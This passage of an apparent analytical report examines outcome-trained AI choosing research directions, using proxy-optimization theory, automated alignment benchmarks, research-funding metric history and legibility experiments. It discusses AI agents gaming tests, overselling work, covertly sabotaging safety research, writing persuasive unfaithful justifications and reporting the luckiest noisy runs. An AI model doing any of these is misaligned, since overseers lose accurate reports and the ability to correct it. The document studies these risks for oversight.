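| Best for the laboratory | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Reward omits safety, which cannot fall below 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Reward omits safety, which can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The last 0.07 of capability costs ten units of safety. A system that cares only about capability will make that trade.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which such losses have no limit. It assumes that, for any level of total value, the states that resources allow and that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Under this assumption, optimization ends at or below any given level of value if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any optimization method and for any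 fixed reward that increases with the attributes it includes.

Neth objects that the theorem assumes an attribute can fall very far, and perhaps it can't. For example, if safety cannot drop below zero and the laboratory starts at 2 for both safety and capability, optimizing capability raises total value from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the assumption rules out any scale of value with a worst possible level, though a proxy can clearly do harm on such a scale too.

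He proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute the reward omits is now above its minimum, and letting it fall to that minimum would leave things worse than they are today, however much everything else improved. Under this condition, full optimization does harm even if the possible losses are limited. Most laboratories would probably accept that the condition holds for honesty, since few would give up all of it for better benchmark scores. But the result describes the end point of optimization, and a laboratory that funds ten directions a year may be far from it.

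Including every attribute in the reward does not remove the danger if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant, has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and is rewarded for both. It won't waste resources, so it ends at a point where it can improve one only by giving up some of the other. But for some rewards that increase with both, that point has the most meals possible and no customer satisfaction.

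Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy measure can be right in almost every case and still be dangerous. At a railway junction with two switches, a system agrees with its overseers about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Similarly, a safety measure that was right about 99 of the laboratory's 100 directions could rank the most harmful one first. They prove that such proxies exist but make no claim about how often training would produce them. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

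### Why safety is harder to put into a reward

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a laboratory can't measure safety as easily as capability. If it could, it could avoid many of these problems. They contrast crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed. Not every fuzzy task is hard to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a bus even though nobody can define exactly what one looks like.

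Capability researchers can usually train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, with quick and clear feedback each time. Alignment research has no such loop, so developers have to judge what to conclude from proxies such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Steering the research takes the same kind of judgment, since someone has to decide whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough.

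Bowkis and colleagues apply this to a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish whether the next is safe to deploy. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not covertly pursuing its own aims. They assume that the agents doing the research are not secretly sabotaging it, though the agents may game a test or oversell unfinished work. Even under this assumption, the assessment can be badly wrong, partly because reviewers miss unfamiliar errors and partly because the pieces of evidence share assumptions.

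Suppose overseers start at even odds that the next agent is safe, then read ten papers that each double those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the agent is unsafe. If all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, leaving about a 33% chance that it is unsafe. The combined estimate could therefore be wrong even if every paper is sound. AI agents make this problem worse because they share weights and training data and can produce more papers than people can compare.

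Agents would have to do these fuzzy tasks well from the start, because later research may come too late to correct an overconfident assessment. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train them. Developers could use related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has without judging the harder tasks. Or they could divide a hard judgment into easier ones, a form of scalable oversight. Some of the parts would still need judgment, and existing methods for combining them do not handle correlated evidence.

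If the argument is right, an outcome-trained system that chooses research directions would learn from an archive with many clear results from capability projects and few from safety projects. A laboratory that wanted to add a safety term to the reward would not know what value to give it. Bowkis and colleagues support this contrast with examples but do not compare error rates in the two fields. The contrast is also partly a matter of degree, since nobody has a precise measure of which capability to develop next either.

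### Ten alignment failures that have benchmarks

Some of safety is measurable. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures for which public benchmarks exist:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in the data a model reads;
- power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and privacy violations.

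For each failure, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

The agents optimized three to five benchmarks at once. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

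A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counted as 0.5. The total was the geometric mean of the shares, so an agent could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others. If a method achieved 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on the third, the ordinary average would be 0.33, but the geometric mean would be 0.

Scores rose on all ten failures. In every case, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in Petri, a test in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries over several turns to provoke the bad behavior. When agents optimized just one benchmark, the results did not generalize, which is good evidence for using several measures of the same value.

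Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each proposing methods, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

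They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The early version's alignment score reached 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agent was optimizing for the Petri score here, so the result is weaker evidence of general improvement than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

The results are evidence against any blanket claim that AI agents can't make measurable progress on alignment. They are weaker evidence against the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, because people had already done much of the fuzzy work, such as choosing the failures, inspecting examples from every candidate benchmark by hand and deciding which benchmarks to keep hidden. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. They also did not test whether the gains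 survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The experiment produced a small example of an unrewarded value slipping. The agents' reward covered only safety, but methods also had to pass a check for clear damage to general knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. Instruction-following scores fell for the reported method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Every drop passed the check because the test had so few questions that it could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Drops on all ten would be very unlikely if they were noise, although the runs were not fully independent.

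### Comparing the remedies

The selection example roughly shows what different remedies can achieve. Suppose the correlation between capability and safety is −0.3, and the laboratory has either an accurate measure of safety or a rough one. The rough measure has a correlation of 0.5 with real safety, and its errors are unrelated to capability. The figures are averages for the ten chosen directions, in standard deviations.

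| How the laboratory chooses | Capability, accurate measure | Safety, accurate measure | Capability, rough measure | Safety, rough measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By capability alone | 1.75 | −0.53 | 1.75 | −0.53 |
| By capability plus safety, equally weighted | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| By capability, among directions that score above average on safety | 1.12 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.04 |
| Seven by capability, three by safety | 1.14 | 0.28 | 1.24 | −0.06 |
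| People veto the ten least safe of the top 20 on capability | 1.35 | 0.35 | 1.37 | −0.05 |

With the rough measure, most of the remedies only bring safety back to about average, so the quality of the measure matters at least as much as how the laboratory uses it.

Adding safety to the reward works best here, but the laboratory has to choose its weight. If safety is measured accurately but given a fifth of capability's weight, it still ends up 0.18 below average. Bringing it up to average takes a weight of about 0.3. Each term added to the reward also covers only the value it measures. Neth likewise points out that all the proxies in a set can miss the same thing.

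If overseers treat safety as a constraint, they don't have to decide how much capability to give up for a given gain in safety. They do have to set a threshold, and a search for higher scores may use up any slack the threshold leaves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimization is safe in their model if the system holds constant every attribute that the reward omits, but they acknowledge that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and partly unknown.

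A reserved budget protects some safety work from competition with capability work, even if nobody can compare the two. The seven unrestricted choices are still biased, so the average across all ten improves less than one might expect. A human veto reduces capability less than any other option in the table, because it starts from a shortlist that is already strong. But it only works against harms that overseers can recognize in a proposal, and they are least likely to recognize the harms of directions they don't understand.

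If the laboratory has no measure of safety, it can still optimize less. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best options instead of always taking the top one. Picking ten directions at random from the top 30 on capability would give 1.16 for capability and −0.35 for safety. This helps little in this example, because the gain and the harm shrink in proportion. It would help much more in Neth's example, where the last small gain in capability caused most of the harm. Overseers who don't know which situation they are in therefore have some reason to stop short of the maximum.

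People could also revise the reward as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent revision can guarantee improvement if the system wastes nothing and the reward always covers the attributes that currently matter most. Neth replies that this requires measuring the attributes that people left out because they couldn't measure them. He more modestly suggests optimizing a proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and looking for a better proxy. With research directions, it may take years to see that things are getting worse, and by then the laboratory will have funded dozens more directions.

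### Whether imitation preserves unmeasured values

An imitation-trained system may pick up values that nobody wrote down. If senior researchers turn down proposals that seem reckless, a system trained on their decisions can learn to do the same without anyone defining recklessness. Outcome training can teach this only if the recklessness affects the results.

But expert judgment is also a proxy. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving system trained to imitate human drivers, which can get better at imitation while getting worse at what people want from it. A system that copied human driving exactly would also speed. The paper also warns that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the true objective.

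Expert judgments of research can also neglect safety. Suppose the laboratory's experts give safety a tenth of the weight they give capability. With the same correlation of −0.3, their ten choices would average 0.36 standard deviations below the mean in safety, and so would the choices of an AI that imitated them perfectly. The experts may neglect safety for the reason described in Holmström and Milgrom's model, since their careers depend on results that others can count.

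Imitation can also lose a value that the experts do hold. If they reject one proposal in 50 on safety grounds, a system that never does so can still match 98% of their verdicts. Overseers would see a high score even though the system missed the decisions they cared about most. Directions unlike any the experts have judged are another risk, because the archive contains no objections to them for the system to learn.

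*Alignment via Generalization* proposes testing a system on proxies it did not see in training, as well as on new examples of the proxies it did see. The laboratory could ask safety specialists for pairs of proposals with similar expected capability gains but clear differences in safety, and keep these pairs out of training. If an imitation-trained system picks the safer proposal only half the time, training on the experts' verdicts did not teach it to care about safety, even if it predicts those verdicts well. The same pairs would work for an outcome-trained system. They can only show that a system neglects a value if the specialists thought to include that value.

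## What happened when research funding followed metrics

Human scientists have also worked under outcome rewards. Since the 1980s, governments and universities in several countries have paid for research according to its publications, citations or effects outside academia. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law is a similar claim about statistical relationships, but Campbell's law also covers the damage to the institution.

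### Australia's payments for publications

In 1995, the Australian government added publication counts to the formula that divided part of its research money among universities. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that each publication earned its university A$761 in 1996, when publications determined the allocation of A$32.1 million. By 2002 the value had risen to A$3,307, and a book counted as five publications. A refereed article earned the same amount in *Nature* as in an obscure journal.

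The formula therefore rewarded universities for publishing more papers in any journal that would accept them. Butler sorted the journals in a large citation database into four equal groups by average citations, then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
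| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

She also looked for other explanations. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra output, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organization CSIRO, which the formula didn't cover, had no similar turning point. This makes the formula a plausible cause, although universities had also gone through a major reorganization in 1988.

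Researchers still disagree about whether quality suffered. Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) reported that Australia's share of publications had risen by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact ranking among 11 countries had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993. She blamed a growing culture of evaluation and funding by publication counts. That explanation fits the dates poorly, because publication counts entered the national funding formula only in 1995, after the ranking had fallen.

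Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and concluded that Butler was wrong. They found that Australia's share of output and the quality of its research both improved after it introduced performance-based funding. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied that universities had known about the policy changes and responded before they formally took effect. She also objected to treating papers in low-impact journals as low-quality papers.

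Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between average and total impact. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each quartile of journals, averaging 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations respectively. If output grows by the percentages in the last column of the table, total citations rise from 1,500 to 1,994, but the average per paper falls from 3.75 to 3.33.

This can't fully reconcile the two sides because, according to Gareev and Peker (2023) in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, van den Besselaar and colleagues also claim that average impact rose. Gareev and Peker's data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021 show that publication output tended to rise with citation impact but fall as the share of papers in top journals rose. Each side could therefore find some support, depending on which measure of quality it used. The Australian case is good evidence that paying for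 papers produces more of them, but much weaker evidence that it makes research worse.

### China's cash rewards

Chinese universities paid scientists directly. The physics department at Nanjing University started around 1990 with $25 for each paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science, an international database. Other universities copied the policy. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities and found payments from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. The average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016, at a time when a university professor earned about $8,600 a year on average. (The salary figure adjusts for purchasing power, so the two amounts are only roughly comparable.)

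The rules favored work that a scientist could publish quickly and repeatedly. One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in the same crystallography journal and collected more than half of the rewards his university paid between 2004 and 2009. He spent those years finding and reporting new crystal structures. The papers may have been sound, but the reward gave him little reason to attempt a longer project.

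China's output of indexed papers rose about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013. Quan and colleagues partly credit the rewards, but they did not test whether universities that paid more also published more, and the country's research spending rose more than 30-fold over the same period. They also found that published corrections to papers by Chinese scholars increased from two in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016. That increase is poor evidence of fraud, because some of it comes from the larger number of papers and a correction may concern an honest mistake.

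In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash rewards for indexed papers and to rely less on paper counts when judging researchers. Quan and colleagues' data end in 2016, so they can't show whether scientists chose different projects after the change. Banning bonuses also leaves other rewards in place if publications still help researchers win jobs and grants.

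### Expert panels and impact cases in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relies more on judgment. Since 1986, panels of experts have periodically graded the research of university departments, and those grades influence how much public funding each university receives. Under the Research Excellence Framework, which began with the 2014 round, the panels also grade impact cases, which are short accounts of how research changed something outside academia, such as a medical treatment or a law. These cases made up 20% of the overall grade in 2014 and 25% in 2021.

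In 2014, a department submitted roughly one impact case for every ten researchers and could trace the benefit to research from as far back as 1993. These rules rewarded slow work and a few large successes, unlike an annual count of papers. But departments wrote up only their successes, so the cases can't show how often their research had any effect.

*The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* cites work linking the British assessments to declines in books, book chapters, conference papers and reports. Only journal articles did not decline. The panels accept books, so researchers and universities may have been acting on guesses about what the panels would prefer. The assessments also may not have caused the change, since publishing habits could have shifted anyway.

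Nicholas Stern's 2016 review for the British government reported concerns that the exercise encouraged safe topics and short-term work. It also described how universities could game the rules, for example by choosing whose work to submit and by claiming papers that new hires had written elsewhere. The next round required universities to include all staff with significant responsibility for research. Expert assessment was also expensive, and the 2014 round cost an estimated £246 million.

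### How poor methods can spread without cheating

All three systems gave people reasons to change their behavior, but a reward can also change a field when no individual responds to it. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) used a computer model of 100 laboratories, none of which cheats, to show how this can happen.

Each laboratory has a level of power, W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect. It also has a level of effort, e, from 1 to 100, which represents how carefully it works. More effort reduces false positives but slows the laboratory down:

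false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

chance of starting a study in each round = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

The results below are for 1,000 rounds. They assume that one new hypothesis in ten is true, that power is fixed at 0.8, and that there are no replication studies. They also assume that a laboratory can always publish a positive result on a new hypothesis but never a negative one.

| Effort | False positive rate | Studies | True discoveries published | False discoveries published | Share of discoveries that are false |
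|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

A laboratory that reduces its effort from 75 to 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers. It makes a few more true discoveries than before, but nearly five times as many false ones.

After each round, the model draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the greatest accumulated rewards, which come mainly from publications, founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath first held power constant and let effort evolve over a million rounds. Effort fell and false discoveries multiplied. When they instead held effort constant and let power evolve, laboratories ended up with methods that confirmed every hypothesis.

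Replication slowed this decline but did not stop it. In one version, laboratories could publish every replication they carried out, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still eventually collapsed, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and the luckiest had the most publications and therefore the most successors. For example, if other laboratories check one result in ten, a laboratory with five false results has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that nobody checks any of them.

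Smaldino and McElreath also checked whether real methods had improved, using 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of improvement over time. This fits their account, but researchers may also have knowingly chosen small studies because they are cheaper. The model's bleak result depends on publication driving success. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real careers also depend on the quality and importance of the work and the esteem of other scientists, which may be enough to protect good methods in some fields.

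Reinforcement learning works similarly, making a model more likely to produce proposals like those that scored well. The model's weights preserve successful habits, much as students carry their supervisor's methods into new laboratories. An AI trained this way to do research could therefore learn to run many noisy experiments and report the best one without intending to deceive its overseers. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment did something close to this during search, when they kept the luckiest of many training runs. Overseers who looked only for deliberate deception could miss the problem.

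### AI tools and the range of topics

Scientists' use of AI tools offers more direct evidence about what gets studied. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI methods and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

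Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a mathematical space where those with similar content lie close together, then measured the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covered. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for samples of papers that used AI than for samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

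Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suggest that research gathers around a few popular results without growing into a connected new field. They found that AI use varied across topics, but this variation had almost no relationship to the topics' popularity, original impact or funding priority. Data availability mattered much more. AI methods work best where plenty of data already exist, so scientists who use them tend to work there.

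The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers. It doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed, and a narrowing that large would be surprising because AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. Scientists who adopt AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI adopters, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data is older machine learning that scientists applied to problems they had chosen themselves.

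*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favorable. It associates AI use with greater novelty and more citations, though the results depend heavily on how scientists use AI. Both findings could be true, because each of a hundred papers can combine ideas in a new way while all hundred study the same few well-documented proteins. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing any one AI paper covered slightly more ground than those citing a non-AI paper, even though AI papers as a group covered less. The laboratory with 100 directions could miss this kind of narrowing if it checked the novelty of each recommendation but not the range of all ten.

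An outcome-trained system may similarly favor fields where experiments are quick and benchmarks exist, because its training archive contains more results from those fields and its predictions there are more confident. If the laboratory follows its recommendations, next year's archive will contain even more results from the same fields.

### Attempts to change the metrics

Three reforms have tried to reduce the use of simple metrics. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks institutions not to use a journal's impact factor, roughly its average number of citations per paper, to judge individual papers or scientists. *The Metric Tide*, a British review from 2015, compared metrics for individual papers with expert panels' grades and found that the two differed significantly. It recommended that metrics support expert judgment without replacing it. The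 Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which European institutions launched in 2022, commits its members to assessing research mainly through qualitative judgment, with peer review at the center.

It is hard to tell whether these commitments changed much. A university can sign a declaration while its hiring committees keep looking up impact factors, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how they decide. Even if committees change how they decide, it takes years to find out whether better research follows.

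The evidence is clearer on changes to the payment rules themselves. Chinese universities increasingly replaced flat payments with ones that depended on the journal's rank. Zhejiang University offered $600 for a paper in *PLOS ONE* in 2008 and nothing in 2015, while its reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $30,000 to $45,000. Spain began paying salary bonuses in 1989 for papers in relatively prestigious journals, and its scientists published more in international journals, as the government had intended. Universities can therefore change which papers they reward, but a journal's rank is only a proxy for a paper's quality.

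Weighting papers by quality may not produce better science than counting them. One comparison concluded that Norway's publication formula, which took account of quality, performed better than Australia's. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that the comparison's evidence contradicts its conclusion.

A bad metric can also be hard to remove once people depend on it. In 1999, the Australian government proposed dropping publication counts because they seemed to have increased volume at the expense of quality. But publications brought in an above-average share of main-scheme funding at more than half of the universities, and over 40% at one. The universities' joint committee argued for keeping the counts, and the government gave in. One university later complained that collecting and checking its publication data cost more than the publications earned.

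### Whether AI researchers would respond in the same way

Human scientists can resist a metric because many want to find out the truth or keep their colleagues' respect, and because they receive conflicting signals from employers, funders and their own fields. Butler suggests that this is why Australian universities responded so differently to the same formula. James Cook University, for example, had its fastest growth in the most cited journals. Outcome training may remove any similar habits from an AI system.

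Training can also change an AI system much faster than funding changes a profession. The Australian figures emerged over years, while Si and colleagues' model went from proposing varied ideas to proposing mostly two within 68 rounds of training. Human scientists can also complain publicly or change employers. An AI system doing research might point out a flaw in its reward if asked, but overseers can't count on that.

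In other ways, AI systems that do research should be easier to manage than human scientists. A laboratory can change an outcome reward without persuading dozens of universities, though teams whose budgets depend on the old score may defend it for the same reasons universities do. The laboratory can also restore a copy of the system from before the bad training, which is impossible with people. If it only changes the reward, the old habits remain in the weights, at least until further training alters them.

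Complete logs make poor methods harder to hide, because overseers can count the attempts behind a positive result. When experiments are short, overseers can also rerun every successful one. Smaldino and McElreath's pessimism about replication need not apply to such experiments, because careless work could no longer avoid being checked by luck. It still applies to directions that take years, since a laboratory can repeat few of them.

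Overseers therefore can't use the size of the effects in Australia or China to predict what an outcome reward will do to an AI researcher. But they should still expect more of whatever the reward counts, and watch how the mix of work changes as well as the total. In Australia, output rose in every group of journals, and only comparing the groups showed how uneven the growth was. A laboratory could track which fields the chosen research directions come from, how long they take and how much data they need.

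A laboratory should also set up a comparison before it adopts the reward. Australia applied its formula to all universities, so Butler had to compare them with hospitals and government agencies. Researchers were still arguing about the results in 2017. The laboratory could have its outcome-trained system choose directions for a randomly selected half of its research groups and let people choose for the rest. Comparing the success rates would take many years, but within the first year the laboratory could see whether the system had moved its groups towards short projects with plenty of data.

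## What requiring a justification costs

Overseers who fear that an outcome reward will distort their research agenda could fund a direction only if its proposal gives reasons they accept. A good track record alone would not be enough. The proposal would have to justify the direction, but it would not have to explain faithfully why the AI chose it.

Under a rule requiring justification, the laboratory may reject good directions that nobody can justify. It may also start projects later and spend effort on persuasion that could have gone into research.

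### Five rejected directions

Suppose the system's ten highest-ranked directions each have a 40% chance of success, so the laboratory can expect 4.0 successes. Experts accept the reasons for only five of them. The laboratory replaces the other five with the best directions that experts do accept, which succeed 25% of the time:

expected successes = 5 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.25

The legibility tax, meaning the performance given up by requiring choices that people can understand, is 0.75 successes, or nearly a fifth of the total. If the overseers allow two unexplained picks, the expected number rises to 7 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.55. In general,

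loss = number rejected × (success rate of rejected directions − success rate of substitutes)

The example assumes that the five directions the experts rejected would succeed as often as the five they accepted, which means the experts' verdicts don't help predict which of the system's favorites will work. The loss depends heavily on this assumption. The table varies it while keeping the average success rate for all ten at 40%.

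| Success rate of accepted five | Success rate of rejected five | Expected successes under the rule | Change from 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 2.75 | −1.25 |
| 40% | 40% | 3.25 | −0.75 |
| 50% | 30% | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| 55% | 25% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 4.25 | +0.25 |

There is no loss when the rejected directions are no better than their substitutes. This can happen because experts are good at spotting failures, or because the laboratory has so many good proposals that it can easily find acceptable substitutes.

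The weak link between experts' scores for proposals and for finished projects suggests that a real laboratory would be near the second row. The NeurIPS reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than good ones, which suggests a row further down. But a system trained on results may already have removed many of the poor directions that experts would have caught. A laboratory could find its own row by funding some rejected directions at random and comparing their success rate with that of approved ones, but distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 25% one would take about 150 directions in each group.

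### Persuasion and delay

If writing, reviewing and defending proposals uses a tenth of the budget, the laboratory can fund nine directions instead of ten, and expected successes fall from 3.25 to about 2.9. An AI system needs few resources to write arguments, so most of that tenth would go to the time people spend reading them.

A system that learns to persuade can also make the rule's drawbacks look smaller than they are. Suppose it gets better at writing plausible but unfaithful reasons, and experts begin to accept all ten of its favorites. Expected successes return to 4.0, so the loss seems to have gone. But the overseers understand the choices no better than before, and they still spend effort on a review that no longer filters anything.

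Delay matters most when compute sits idle during review. If each direction takes a year and each review takes three months, then in five years the laboratory completes four rounds instead of five. At 3.25 successes per round, it gets 13 successes instead of 16.25. It could avoid most of this loss by reviewing the next proposals while the current projects run, but it would then have to decide without those projects' final results.

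### Models trained to give checkable answers

The best-known measurement of a legibility tax comes from mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained an OpenAI model on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on the original model's.

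The researchers then trained the model, the "prover", together with a much smaller "verifier" that learned to predict whether a solution was correct. Sometimes the prover had to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and sometimes a wrong one that would fool it. After several rounds, contractors could check the solutions it wrote when asked for a correct one about as well as they had checked the original model's. The prover was much more accurate than the original model, but less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%, a "legibility tax" of 20 percentage points.

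The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work, though they may also have chosen poor training settings.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the accuracy loss from requiring checkable solutions by using two models. One learned only to solve problems, and the other, a "translator", rewrote its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model that had to do both jobs was right 22.3% of the time, although it could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. No human tested whether the translations were easier to check.

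Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time on test problems. The translator can still give a derivation that the solver never used. Such a derivation would satisfy a rule that requires only a justification, so a laboratory could let one system choose research directions and another justify them. But Kim and Lee trained their models on 16,000 problems with known answers, and no laboratory has an archive of finished research directions close to that size.

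The loss in performance can also be small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward that discouraged a reasoning model from mixing languages in its written reasoning. The text became more readable, mathematics scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. But writing in one language is only a modest step toward legibility, because a reader can follow every sentence and still not see why the argument works.

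Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a tradeoff between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helps weaker models. For each of 12 open models, they gave the start of its reasoning to two weaker models and checked whether those models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate and ranked first. A capable model's reasoning can therefore still help weaker readers, at least when those readers are other language models.

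All these experiments used tasks with known answers, and most measured whether a reader could check a finished solution. A funding committee has to judge a proposal before anyone has done the work, so the 20-point gap is a poor estimate of what the laboratory would lose.

### Agents that had to follow a workflow

Overseers can also demand reasons at every step of a project. While developing their weak-to-strong agents, Wen and colleagues tried prescribing a workflow: propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick check, run the full training, analyze the results and repeat. Agents given this workflow did worse than agents without one. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow made a plan and went on to a full training run. Agents without it first tested the assumption with a small experiment and started full training only if the assumption held.

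The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the agents began. This made progress much worse, although giving each agent a broad direction had helped. Many of the prepared ideas sounded principled but didn't work. Agents committed to these ideas kept using compute on them after early bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else.

These findings come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues have not confirmed them at full scale. If they hold up, a laboratory should ask the system for reasons when it commits to a direction, but not for each step. It should also let the system run experiments that need few resources without justifying them, because their results may supply the reasons that overseers want.

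### Novel proposals and human funders

Human funders have long required justifications, and their reviewers tend to mark down unusual work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because specialists see more flaws. Overseers who know a field well may therefore reject more proposals.

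Random assignment makes it unlikely that the novel proposals scored lower because they went to harsher reviewers. But the study compared scores, not research results, so the reviewers may have been right that novel projects fail more often. The laboratory loses successes by penalizing novelty only if the novel directions it rejects are better than the familiar ones it funds instead.

Some funders avoid the problem by choosing people and letting them choose their projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute supports scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure, while the NIH grants are shorter and go to specific projects that reviewers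 have assessed. The paper estimated that the institute's support increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%. The institute's scientists also produced more papers that drew unusually little attention, which would be expected if they were taking more risks.

The institute did not choose scientists at random, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could observe. The institute's support also brings money and prestige, so tolerance for failure may not explain the whole effect. The equivalent for an AI researcher would be several years of compute, awarded on its track record, without having to justify each direction.

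### The case for process supervision

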